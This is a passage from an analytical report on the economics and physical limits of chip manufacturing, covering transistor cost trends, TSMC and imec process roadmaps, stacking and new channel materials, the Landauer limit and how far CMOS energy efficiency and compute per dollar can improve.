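| Starting point | $18,000 | 36 | 100 billion | $5.00 |
| Density doubles, price rises 40% | $25,200 | 36 | 200 billion | $3.50 |
| Density rises 20%, price rises 50% | $27,000 | 36 | 120 billion | $6.25 |
| The same, with more defects | $27,000 | 30 | 120 billion | $7.50 |

When density doubled at each node, it rose much faster than the price of a wafer, so each transistor became cheaper. If density rises 20 percent and the wafer price rises 50 percent, each transistor costs 25 percent more (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). Defects can raise the cost further, because the customer pays for the whole wafer, including the chips that don't work.

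### Did transistors stop getting cheaper at 28 nm?

In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops three-dimensional chips, argued that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling at the 28 nm node. Milind Shah, Google's head of chip packaging, supported the claim at the 2023 International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), a leading conference on transistors. By Or-Bach's account, Shah said that transistor cost had usually fallen to 0.7 times that of the previous node, but had stayed flat since 28 nm. Sims's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years* reports that Shah's chart showed the price of 100 million logic gates. It also cites trade-press estimates that wafer prices at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, doubled in the two years after 2014 and could have reached $20,000 for a "3 nm" wafer.

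If Shah's chart doesn't adjust for inflation, its flat price means that transistors became about a fifth cheaper in real terms between 2014 and 2023, because US consumer prices rose by nearly 30 percent. But in the decades before, transistors became that much cheaper every year.

The consultancy Creative Strategies thinks the cost per transistor is now rising. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make with TSMC's N5 process and about $11 with A16, three generations later. These figures come from the consultancy's own model. Bajarin is more confident in the direction than in the exact numbers, and gives a range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens of dollars.

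The N5 figure looks reasonable. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion transistors and uses a refined version of N5, so its silicon would cost about $1,120 under the model, slightly above Epoch AI's estimate of less than $960. The A16 figure is harder to check and depends on assumed wafer prices. Those prices include TSMC's profit, so part of the increase could come from strong demand rather than more difficult manufacturing.

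Earlier warnings of rising costs had a similar weakness. In an IEDM keynote summarised in *Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan, 2016), Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM pointed out that all the charts showing costs rising after 28 nm came from one report by the consultancy IBS, and that IBS had used a model. Foundries, which make chips for other companies, don't publish their prices. Intel said its costs were still on track but kept its wafer costs secret. Yeric also argued that forecasters tend to judge a new node by its early results and underestimate how much it will improve as the factory gains experience.

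The cost per transistor also depends on how many chips a company sells, because designing a chip and making its masks, the templates for its patterns, cost the same for thousands of chips as for millions. In Yeric's figures, the cost per transistor kept falling for a chip that sold 100 million units but was much flatter for one that sold 300,000. Both sides could therefore have been right about different products in 2016.

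The prices of finished AI chips are not enough to determine whether silicon is still getting cheaper per transistor. Nvidia's GB300 gave buyers 2.5 times as many transistors per dollar as the P100. But the silicon that does the arithmetic accounts for only about 3 percent of a B200's selling price, so the cost of that silicon per transistor could have risen over the same period.

There is fairly good evidence that the rapid decline in cost ended in the 2010s. The evidence that costs have since doubled is much weaker because it rests on one model.

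### TSMC's next processes

A14 is TSMC's next full generation after its "2 nm" process, N2. TSMC (2025) plans to start production in 2028 and says A14 will raise logic density by more than 20 percent over N2. It also expects chips to run up to 15 percent faster at the same power, or use up to 30 percent less power at the same speed. The company appears to be on schedule, as Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* that customers can now get a nearly final design kit.

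N2 entered production in late 2025, so A14 will bring a 20 percent gain in density after about three years. At that rate, density would double about every 11 years. A14 will lower the cost of a transistor only if its wafers cost less than 1.2 times as much as N2 wafers, assuming the same share of chips work. If the transistors also switch 15 percent faster, the wafer price could rise by 38 percent without raising the silicon cost of an operation (1.2 × 1.15 = 1.38).

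Memory is one reason density has grown slowly. Processors keep the data they use most often in SRAM, a fast memory built from the same transistors as the logic. Or-Bach notes that SRAM cells stopped shrinking at the 5 nm node, so they have taken up a growing share of the area in designs that use a lot of memory.

A14 should bring some relief. TSMC's Kevin Zhang, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*, gives a density gain of 1.23 times for logic and at least 1.2 times for chips that mix logic with other circuits. Suppose SRAM fills 30 percent of such a chip. If its cells stayed the same size, the whole chip would become only 1.15 times denser:

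1 ÷ (0.7 ÷ 1.23 + 0.3) ≈ 1.15

Reaching 1.2 would require the memory to become about 14 percent denser as well. This suggests SRAM is shrinking again, though more slowly than logic.

TSMC (2026) plans smaller steps after A14, with two variants due in 2029. A13 will reduce a chip's area by 6 percent, and A12 will deliver power through the back of the chip. TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that developing a new generation, building the factories and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years. Any process that will be in high-volume production by the early 2030s is therefore already in development.

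### imec's roadmap to 2038

The most detailed public plan for later generations comes from imec, a Belgian research institute that tests new chip technology with manufacturers. Its 2026 roadmap lists physical dimensions as well as node names. Gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring gates, largely sets the width of a logic cell, the standard block from which designers build circuits. Multiplying gate pitch by cell height gives a measure of cell area. The dimensions below come from Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) and TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026).

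| Node | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

The figure for A14 matches TSMC's, which is a good sign for the method. From 2026 to 2038, density rises 3.2-fold, which is 1.7 doublings, or one every seven years. Price-performance would need 4.8 doublings over the same period to keep doubling every 2.5 years. Density would supply about a third of them if wafer prices stayed flat, and fewer if they rose.

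Most of the gain would come from shorter cells. Engineers measure a cell's height by the number of parallel wires, or tracks, that fit across it. An N2 cell has six tracks 22 nanometres apart, which gives the 132 nanometres in the table. imec expects later cells to need only three. Halving the number of tracks would double the density, while finer wires would multiply it by 1.3 and closer gates by 1.2. Designers would struggle to halve the number of tracks again, because a cell needs some wires to connect its transistors.

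This progress is slower than people expected a few years ago. A two-input NAND gate, one of the simplest logic cells, has four transistors and is usually three gate pitches wide. With imec's dimensions, that is about 210 million transistors per square millimetre at N2 and 680 million at A3. Some other cells pack transistors more tightly, but the billion per square millimetre that Veedrac expected by 2028 now looks about a decade late.

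The industry's 2015 roadmap was more pessimistic and proved more accurate. *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (Physics Today, 2016) reports that the roadmap predicted shrinking transistors would become uneconomical by 2021 and that manufacturers would stack them instead. Gates in the "3 nm" generation were already about 48 nanometres apart, the same distance that imec lists for N2, so the roadmap was roughly right about gate spacing. But density kept rising because wires became finer and cells became shorter, and manufacturers have been slower to stack transistors than the roadmap suggested.

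### New transistors and new ways to print and power them

N2 and A14 use gate-all-around transistors. In the previous design, the FinFET, current flows through an upright fin of silicon and the gate covers three of its sides. A gate-all-around transistor replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet. This gives the gate better control over the current, so less leaks through when the transistor is off. Stacking the sheets also takes less width than placing fins side by side. imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* projects that the design will last at least three generations.

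The next step is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. CMOS circuits pair an n-type transistor, which turns on when its gate voltage is high, with a p-type transistor, which turns on when its gate voltage is low. The two now sit side by side with a gap between them, but a CFET stacks one on top of the other. Always Be Curious cites experiments at Intel in which stacking made logic circuits 30 to 50 percent smaller.

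imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes two ways to build a CFET. In the first, the manufacturer grows all the layers on one wafer and forms both transistors from them together, which requires etching and filling very deep, narrow structures. In the second, the manufacturer makes the two transistors separately. The individual steps are easier, but the manufacturer has to repeat some of them and flip the wafer twice, which bends the wafer and makes the parts hard to align. imec thinks the first method will reach factories sooner.

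Both are still far from production. In 2026 imec improved the electrical contacts on the back of the wafer and raised the share of lower transistors that survived manufacturing from 45 to 85 percent. But a commercial chip with 100 billion transistors needs almost all of them to work. TSMC has shown a CFET test circuit with about 1,000 transistors.

CFETs also do not make chips faster by themselves. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs for adoption in the logic technology* describes simulations of a ring oscillator, a loop of simple gates that engineers use to measure speed. At the A7 node, the CFET version could match the speed of an N2 circuit if designers reduced the unwanted electrical coupling around the gates. At A5 and A3, it needed further changes to the transistor just to keep that speed. imec adds that a new type of transistor requires large investments in equipment,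 so chip makers are reluctant to adopt one unless it will last for several generations.

The expected date for CFETs has already moved. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038, CFET transistors become viable* (Shilov, 2026) reports that imec's June 2026 roadmap listed CFETs as a candidate for production around 2033. By November, imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, did not expect commercial use until 2036, according to 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). IBM says its own stacked design could reach mass production within five years, but no company has announced a production schedule.

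Two other changes would help existing transistors as well as CFETs. The first is backside power delivery. In most chips, power enters from the top and loses energy as it passes through 15 or more layers of wiring to reach the transistors. Moving the power wires to the back shortens the path and leaves more room for signal wires on the front. To do this, the manufacturer must bond the wafer to a second one and grind away most of the original silicon, which adds steps and therefore cost. imec treats backside power as a requirement for CFETs.

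The second change is high-NA lithography. The most advanced machines print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The smallest feature they can print is approximately

smallest feature ≈ 0.32 × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, or numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. Raising it from 0.33 to 0.55 shrinks the smallest feature from 13 to 8 nanometres. A factory can then print some patterns in one exposure instead of two or more, which saves time and avoids alignment errors. But the new optics shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold, so each exposure covers half the area, and the largest AI chips no longer fit in a single exposure. Whether high-NA lowers the price of a wafer depends on which effect is larger. Intel accepted the first commercial machine in December 2025. imec's targets for 2038 may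 require another generation of optics, with an NA of 0.75.

### Stacking finished chips

Manufacturers can also raise density without changing the transistor, by stacking one finished chip on another. AMD already sells processors with extra memory attached this way. TSMC plans to start stacking A14 chips on other A14 chips in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections in a given area as in its N2 stacks.

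Stacking fits more transistors into the same area, but the buyer pays for every layer. 快科技 reports that Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor, which arranges its logic in three dimensions, has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, a 53.5 percent improvement. If the chip uses two full layers of silicon, each layer holds fewer transistors per square millimetre than before.

Stacking can still save money if each layer uses the cheapest suitable process, an approach imec calls CMOS 2.0. Memory cells have barely shrunk since the 5 nm node, so a designer could put them on an older, cheaper wafer and reserve the newest process for logic. If memory takes up half the area and the older wafer costs half as much, the silicon becomes 25 percent cheaper, before counting the cost of joining the layers. The designer can make that saving only once, although it would grow if wafers for the newest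 process kept getting more expensive.

Defects limit how far stacking can go. If 60 percent of the chips on each of two wafers work, and the factory bonds the wafers together before cutting them, only 36 percent of the pairs will have two good chips (0.6 × 0.6). Each working transistor then costs two-thirds more than it would without stacking. Testing the chips first and joining only the good ones avoids most of this loss, but each join can also fail. If each of 12 joins has a 98 percent chance of success, only 78 percent of the stacks work. Bajarin describes this problem in the memory of AI chips, where memory chips that pass their own tests still produce many faulty stacks.

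Heat is a harder problem for logic. Two layers produce twice the heat of one, but it has to escape through the same surface, and heat from the layer farther from the cooler must pass through the other layer first. Shrinking the transistors helps only a little. An A14 chip running at N2's speed would use at best 0.7 times the power per transistor and have 1.2 times as many transistors in a given area, so one layer would produce 0.84 times as much heat per square millimetre as N2, and two layers would produce 1.68 times as much.

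According to Shilov's account of the roadmap, imec expects both CFETs and stacked chips to make local hot spots worse. Designers can run stacked logic more slowly, leave parts of it off or pay for better cooling, but each option gives up some of the benefit of stacking. Memory is the easiest thing to stack because it runs cooler than busy logic. Stacking memory also brings data closer to the circuits that do the arithmetic, which can make a chip more useful even if its transistors are no cheaper.

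### Replacing the silicon in the channel

A more radical option is to replace the silicon channel, the part of the transistor that carries current, and keep the rest of the chip. As a gate gets shorter, the channel must get thinner, or the gate can no longer shut off the current. Silicon conducts poorly once it is a few nanometres thick, because electrons scatter off its surfaces. Some other materials still conduct well at about one nanometre. The leading candidates are carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, and two-dimensional materials such as molybdenum disulphide, which forms sheets three atoms thick.

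Researchers have built working processors from both. In 2019, a team at MIT made a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 carbon-nanotube transistors and ran a simple program on it. In 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai made a 32-bit processor from 5,900 molybdenum disulphide transistors. It ran at only a few thousand cycles a second. The B200 has at least 14 million times as many transistors as either processor and runs at billions of cycles a second.

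Carbon nanotubes are difficult to purify and arrange. Some of them behave like metal wires, so a gate cannot turn them off. The MIT team used a supply in which about one tube in 10,000 was metallic and designed the logic to work despite them. A competitive chip would also need many parallel, evenly spaced tubes in each transistor so that all its transistors carried nearly the same current.

Two-dimensional materials avoid the problem of metallic tubes and are now closer to factory production. In June 2026, imec, TSMC and the lithography company ASML used standard production equipment to make both n-type and p-type transistors from these materials on a full-size 300-millimetre wafer. The transistors were 50 nanometres apart, almost as close as in N2, and 94 percent of them worked (James, 2026, *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling*). *TSMC, ASML and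 Imec push 2D transistors toward manufacturing* (Wang, 2026) calls the result a step from the laboratory towards manufacturing.

If each transistor has a 94 percent chance of working, though, a circuit of 100 transistors would have about a 0.2 percent chance of working without spares (0.94¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002). Manufacturers also have to grow the sheets with very few defects across a whole wafer. It is also difficult to attach metal contacts without adding too much resistance and to cover such a smooth surface with an even insulating layer.

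The roadmaps leave plenty of time for this work. Always Be Curious places two-dimensional channels at the A2 node, around 2041, while Wccftech describes another imec roadmap that puts them between 2043 and 2046. The new channels would not make wafers cheaper, since a factory would still have to print the same fine wires and take extra steps to add the new material. Their main potential economic benefit is that shorter gates could fit more transistors on each wafer. Manufacturers can also add both kinds of material at temperatures low enough not to damage finished circuits, so a factory might eventually build several layers of transistors on one wafer instead of making and joining separate chips.

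## How little energy can an ordinary chip use, and what does that cost?

Electricity adds only about 5 percent to the price of an H100 over three years, but chips keep getting cheaper while the price of electricity doesn't fall. If that continues, the energy used per operation will eventually determine how cheap computing can get. Physics sets an absolute minimum on that energy for chips that discard information as they work, and the practical minimum for CMOS circuits is much higher.

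### The least heat for one bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the amount in a few steps. A memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Resetting the memory to 0 leaves only one possible state, so its entropy falls to zero. Under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q entering surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which gives the Landauer limit:

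Q ≥ kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. Cooling the chip does not reduce the total energy needed. At 77 kelvin the limit is about a quarter as high, but even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy pumping the heat up to room temperature to bring the total back to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Ordinary logic erases information constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. If the inputs are random, two bits of information go in and only 0.81 bits come out. The gate must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, unless the circuit keeps enough information to run backwards, as reversible circuits do.

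Some physicists and philosophers have doubted Landauer's argument. Frank (2019) replies in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* that the argument follows from basic statistical physics, and that critics often overlook the difference between random bits and computed ones. Moving a random bit from memory to the surroundings need not raise total entropy, because the bit was already unpredictable. A computed bit depends on other bits in the machine. Once it has turned into heat, nobody can recover that relationship, so total entropy has permanently risen.

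### Testing the limit

Erasing one bit releases so little heat that nobody tested the limit directly for fifty years. Bérut's group in Lyon published the first test in 2012, using a silica bead two micrometres wide as a one-bit memory. A laser that flicked between two spots held the bead in water, and the bead's position, left or right, stood for 0 or 1. To erase the bit, the researchers dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the spots, moved the water to drag the bead left, and then raised the barrier again.

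Slower erasure released less heat. The excess over the predicted minimum of 0.69 kT was inversely proportional to the time taken, and extrapolating to infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, close to that minimum. A ten-second erasure still released about twice the minimum. The barrier was too low for erasure to succeed every time, so the result includes only the trials in which the bead ended up on the correct side.

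In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) fixed this with a higher barrier. They tracked a fluorescent particle with a camera and pushed it with electric fields that they updated every 10 milliseconds. Full erasure took 0.71 kT of work, with an uncertainty of 0.03. They then repeated nearly the same movements without biasing the particle towards either side, so it could still end up in two places and nothing was erased. This took only 0.05 kT, which is strong evidence that erasure takes work because information is lost, not because the particle is moved.

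Experiments with other kinds of hardware have given similar results. In *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, Neri and López-Suárez (2016) came close to the limit with a tiny mechanical device. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes further tests with a trapped ion and with single electrons at about 0.1 kelvin.

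For *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), Shimizu, Chida and colleagues counted individual electrons in a room-temperature silicon cell of the type used in computer memory (DRAM). The cell released more heat than the Landauer limit however slowly they erased it, and the gap widened as they made errors rarer. Unlike a bead between two laser spots, which can rest on either side, a DRAM cell has only one resting state, so it holds a bit by trapping charge away from that state. When the transistor switches on, the charge rushes out and its energy becomes heat. Shimizu and colleagues expect the same problem in most circuits made of transistors and capacitors, which would cover nearly all of today's electronics.

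### The price of reliability

A switch that used only the Landauer limit would also be too unreliable for a computer. Random thermal motion can push a bit over the barrier that separates 0 from 1. For a barrier of energy E, *Power dissipation in spintronic devices* gives the probability of such an error as

p = e^(−E/kT), so E = kT ln(1/p)

A simple switch turns at least this much energy into heat each time it switches. If a chip has 100 billion transistors and a tenth of them switch in each of a billion cycles a second, they switch about 3 × 10²⁶ times a year in total. Keeping errors down to one a year takes about 61 kT per switching event, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is 88 times the Landauer limit. *Energy dissipation and error probability in fault-tolerant binary switching* (2012) puts the minimum for a practical switch at twice the energy this formula gives.

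Neural networks tolerate some errors, but accepting them saves little energy. If one switching operation in a million could fail, each would still need 14 kT, 20 times the Landauer limit. This 10²⁰-fold increase in the error rate would cut the energy only about fourfold. *Beyond Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relations* (2021) calculates that abrupt switching uses at least 2.8 kT per bit of information, however many errors the designer accepts.

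Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Murphy, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series*, simulated chains of CMOS circuits that together store one bit. Longer chains made fewer errors, but raising the voltage achieved the same reliability with less heat. The time between errors grows exponentially with the square of the voltage, but more slowly with the length of the chain, because an error can start at one point and spread. The simulations cover voltages only up to about twice the theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts, far below the 700 to 1,000 millivolts of ordinary logic. *Introduction to Reversible Computing* reaches a similar conclusion about error-correcting codes, because the relevant energy is the total for all the bits in the code.

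### Wires cost more than switches

Most of the energy in a modern chip probably goes into charging wires. Charging a wire to voltage V and then discharging it turns CV² of energy into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt. One micrometre of wire on a current chip has a capacitance of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ farads. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging it uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 400 times the minimum for a reliable switch.

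Shrinking transistors has not solved this. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) found in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that the capacitance of a given length of wire stayed about the same in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Meanwhile, the total length of wire on a chip has grown to kilometres. The table combines their figures for current hardware with the minimums worked out above.

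| Event | Joules | Multiple of kT |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit at the Landauer limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.7 |
| Switching, with one error a year per chip | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 61 |
| Charging and discharging 1 micrometre of wire | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 24,000 |
| One 16-bit operation, arithmetic only | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 36 million |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 140 million |
| Reading a bit from external memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.2 billion |

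Fetching a 16-bit number from external memory therefore takes as much energy as about 500 operations on it.

The industry does not expect to get close to the minimum energy a switch needs. Its roadmap projects that the energy of a typical logic signal will level off around 2030 at 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, 800 times what a reliable switch needs, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023). In *Industry perspective*, Frank and Edwards (2025) also see diminishing returns in the roadmaps. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion because they work at Vaire, which develops reversible chips. But the 2022 roadmap itself projected only about a twofold gain in the energy efficiency of logic gates over 15 years.

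### A limit for whole operations

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient an entire CMOS processor could become. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = (Q × N) + (c × L × M × V²)

Q is the heat per transistor switch and N is the number of switches per operation. For the wires, c is the capacitance per metre, L the average length, M the number of wires charged per operation and V the supply voltage. The model leaves out leakage, which is small enough to ignore in current transistors, at least while the voltage stays high enough to turn them off properly.

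| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | earlier estimates for reliable switches |
| N | 30 to 3,000 | a 4-bit multiplier, with or without overhead |
| c | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | a tenth of today's value, up to today's |
| L | 12.5 to 190 nm | five times the distance between gates |
| M | 30 to 3,000 | one wire per switch |
| V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | leakage at the low end, the roadmap at the high end |

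The number of switches is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. Typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each cycle, so the minimum is 30. The maximum of 3,000 assumes that every transistor switches and that control circuits multiply the total by ten. Nvidia's H100 seems to have about that much overhead. It has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is still ten times as many as a multiplier alone would need.

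Ho and colleagues then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value from each range and calculating the result. They spread the draws evenly on a logarithmic scale and allowed for unknown correlations between the quantities. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. If energy grows with the square of the number of bits, the limit at 16 bits is a sixteenth of that, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, so CMOS could become about 200 times more efficient, which is 7.7 doublings. If efficiency keeps doubling every two years, as it has for leading AI chips, this version of Koomey's law could hold for another 15 years.

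The paper's published range for the wires seems to come from a calculation that didn't square the voltage. With the voltage squared, the wires alone would allow between 2.4 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, so the published upper end is ten times too low. The central estimate is close to what the correct formula gives, so the error probably didn't affect it.

### Voltage, wire length and precision

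Wire energy depends on the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut it twelvefold. CMOS can in theory work at 36 millivolts, but a transistor would then carry only four times as much current when on as when off, which is too small a difference for complex logic. One study that Ho and colleagues cite found that a multiplier uses the least energy at about 0.2 volts, because below that it runs so slowly that leakage outweighs the savings. Another argues that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts. If that is right, the efficiency limit is about a third of what the model gives at the middle of its voltage range.

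The low end for wire length is even more optimistic. It assumes gates 2.5 nanometres apart, while imec's roadmap has them 39 nanometres apart in 2038. The rule that wires are five times as long as the distance between gates is also shaky. Ho and colleagues checked it by working backwards from the H100's power use. They assumed a supply of 1 volt and got an average length of about 240 nanometres, but at 0.7 volts the same calculation gives about 490 nanometres.

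A more cautious estimate uses the industry roadmap's values for all three wire quantities: no improvement in capacitance, gates 38 nanometres apart and a supply of 0.6 volts. With 300 switches per operation, the middle of the model's range, the limit falls to 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 4 bits and 1.5 × 10¹³ at 16 bits, the latter only 11 times better than the H100. Most of the 200-fold improvement therefore depends on advances in wires and voltage that the industry does not plan to make.

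The model also includes only the wires close to the arithmetic. At its central estimate, a 4-bit operation uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, but reading a 4-bit number from external memory currently uses 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. A chip would have to use each number in nearly 100,000 operations before the arithmetic used as much energy as the reading. Training reuses numbers heavily, but generating text reuses each one only a few hundred times, so unless memory improves too, the energy it uses will limit text generation to a much lower efficiency.

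The 16-bit limit is probably too low because it assumes that energy grows with the square of a number's length. That is true of multiplication, but the work of storing and moving numbers grows only in proportion to their length. If all the energy grew in proportion to length, the 16-bit limit would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵, four times higher. Current chips fall between the two rules. Nvidia's Rubin and AMD's MI455X perform eight to nine times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16, whereas the square rule implies 16 times as many and the proportional rule implies four times.

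### The chips of 2026

The table compares these two chips with the central estimate, assuming that each draws 2 kilowatts at full speed, which is plausible for their size.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per joule | Room left | 4-bit operations per joule | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 200× | – | – |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2.0 × 10¹² | 145× | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 270× |
| AMD MI455X | 2.5 × 10¹² | 115× | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 235× |
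| Central estimate of the limit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | – | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | – |

The 4-bit comparison is more reliable because it doesn't depend on an assumption about how energy changes with precision. It implies that about eight doublings remain, or four using the roadmap's values for wires and voltage.

The number of 16-bit operations a chip can do per joule has less than doubled since the H100. The new chips do 12 to 14 times as many 4-bit operations per joule as the H100 does 16-bit operations, so most of the recent energy saving has come from using shorter numbers.

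### From joules to dollars

The cost of an operation has two parts:

cost per operation = (chip price ÷ operations over its life) + (price of a joule ÷ operations per joule)

At 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 5.1 × 10⁷ joules. If chips were free and reached the 16-bit limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, a dollar would buy about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. An H100 that costs $26,000 and runs at peak speed for three years delivers about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, not counting electricity. The gap is a factor of about 4,000, or 12 doublings. At one doubling every 1.7 to 2.5 years, closing it would take 20 to 30 years. At the price Google pays for it, the TPU v6e is already two and a half doublings closer to the limit than the H100.

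The factor of 4,000 is the product of two smaller ones:

20 (free chips) × 200 (better energy efficiency) ≈ 4,000

If chips were free but used as much energy as an H100, computing would be only about 20 times cheaper, or about 4.3 doublings. The other 7.7 doublings require lower energy use. Efficiency and price-performance have been improving at about the same rate, so efficiency would probably reach its limit first. After that, cheaper chips could supply at most about four more doublings. The last would be the hardest, because the price of a chip would have to fall from the cost of its electricity to zero.

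Ho and colleagues calculate that, at the efficiency limit, a year of the world's primary energy would power about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations, roughly 10 billion times as many as it took to train GPT-4. At 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, that energy would cost about $10 trillion.

### What would raise or lower the floor

The table changes one assumption at a time. The 4-bit row uses Nvidia's B200, at its estimated price of $32,000, so that both sides of the comparison use 4-bit arithmetic.

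| Assumption | FLOP per dollar with free chips | FLOP per dollar from today's chip | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 12.0 |
| Electricity at 3.5 cents | 3.0 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 13.0 |
| Electricity at 10 cents | 1.0 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 11.5 |
| Cooling adds 30% to energy use | 1.1 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 11.6 |
| A third of peak speed, a third of the power | 1.5 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 13.6 |
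| A third of peak speed, full power | 5 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 12.0 |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 13.0 |
| Efficiency limit five times lower | 3 × 10²¹ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9.7 |
| Efficiency limit five times higher | 7.5 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 14.3 |
| Roadmap values for wires and voltage | 8 × 10²⁰ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 7.7 |

Halving the price of electricity adds only one doubling, and cooling matters even less. Low utilisation always raises the chip cost per operation, but it raises the electricity cost per operation only if the chip keeps drawing power while it waits for data. Real chips fall between the two cases in the table.

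The largest uncertainty is the efficiency limit. With the roadmap's values for wires and voltage, efficiency can double fewer than eight more times, enough for 13 to 19 years. Cotra's forecast levels off at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, after six orders of magnitude of improvement. None of these cases reaches that level, and the closest, 4-bit arithmetic, reaches about a quarter of it.

Running chips at their most efficient voltage may also cost more than it saves, because transistors switch more slowly as the voltage falls. Of every $100 that a buyer now spends on an H100 and its electricity, about $95 goes on the chip. If a lower voltage cut the energy per operation to a fifth but made the chip ten times slower, doing the same work in the same time would take ten times as many chips and cost about $951. Buyers would accept such slow chips only if they became far cheaper, so the price of silicon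 will affect how close computers get to their energy limit.

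## Can reversible or superconducting circuits get below that energy?

An ordinary chip discards information it no longer needs, along with the electric charge that represented it. Physics doesn't require either loss. A circuit that keeps both can in principle use far less energy than the limit for conventional CMOS, but it has to run slowly. Superconducting circuits avoid most of the slowness but need refrigeration.

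### Logic that keeps its inputs

Landauer's limit applies to erasing a bit, not to processing one. An ordinary AND gate must release heat because its inputs can't always be recovered from its output. Thermodynamics sets no minimum heat for a gate that keeps enough information to recover its inputs.

The Toffoli gate does this for the AND operation. It has three inputs and three outputs:

(a, b, c) → (a, b, c XOR (a AND b))

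The gate flips the third bit, c, if the first two, a and b, are both 1, and otherwise changes nothing. Each of the eight possible inputs gives a different output, so no information is lost, and applying the gate a second time restores the original bits. If c starts at 0, the third output is a AND b. If c starts at 1, the third output is a NAND b, and designers can build any logic circuit from NAND. The Fredkin gate, which swaps two bits if a third is 1, can also be used to build any logic circuit.

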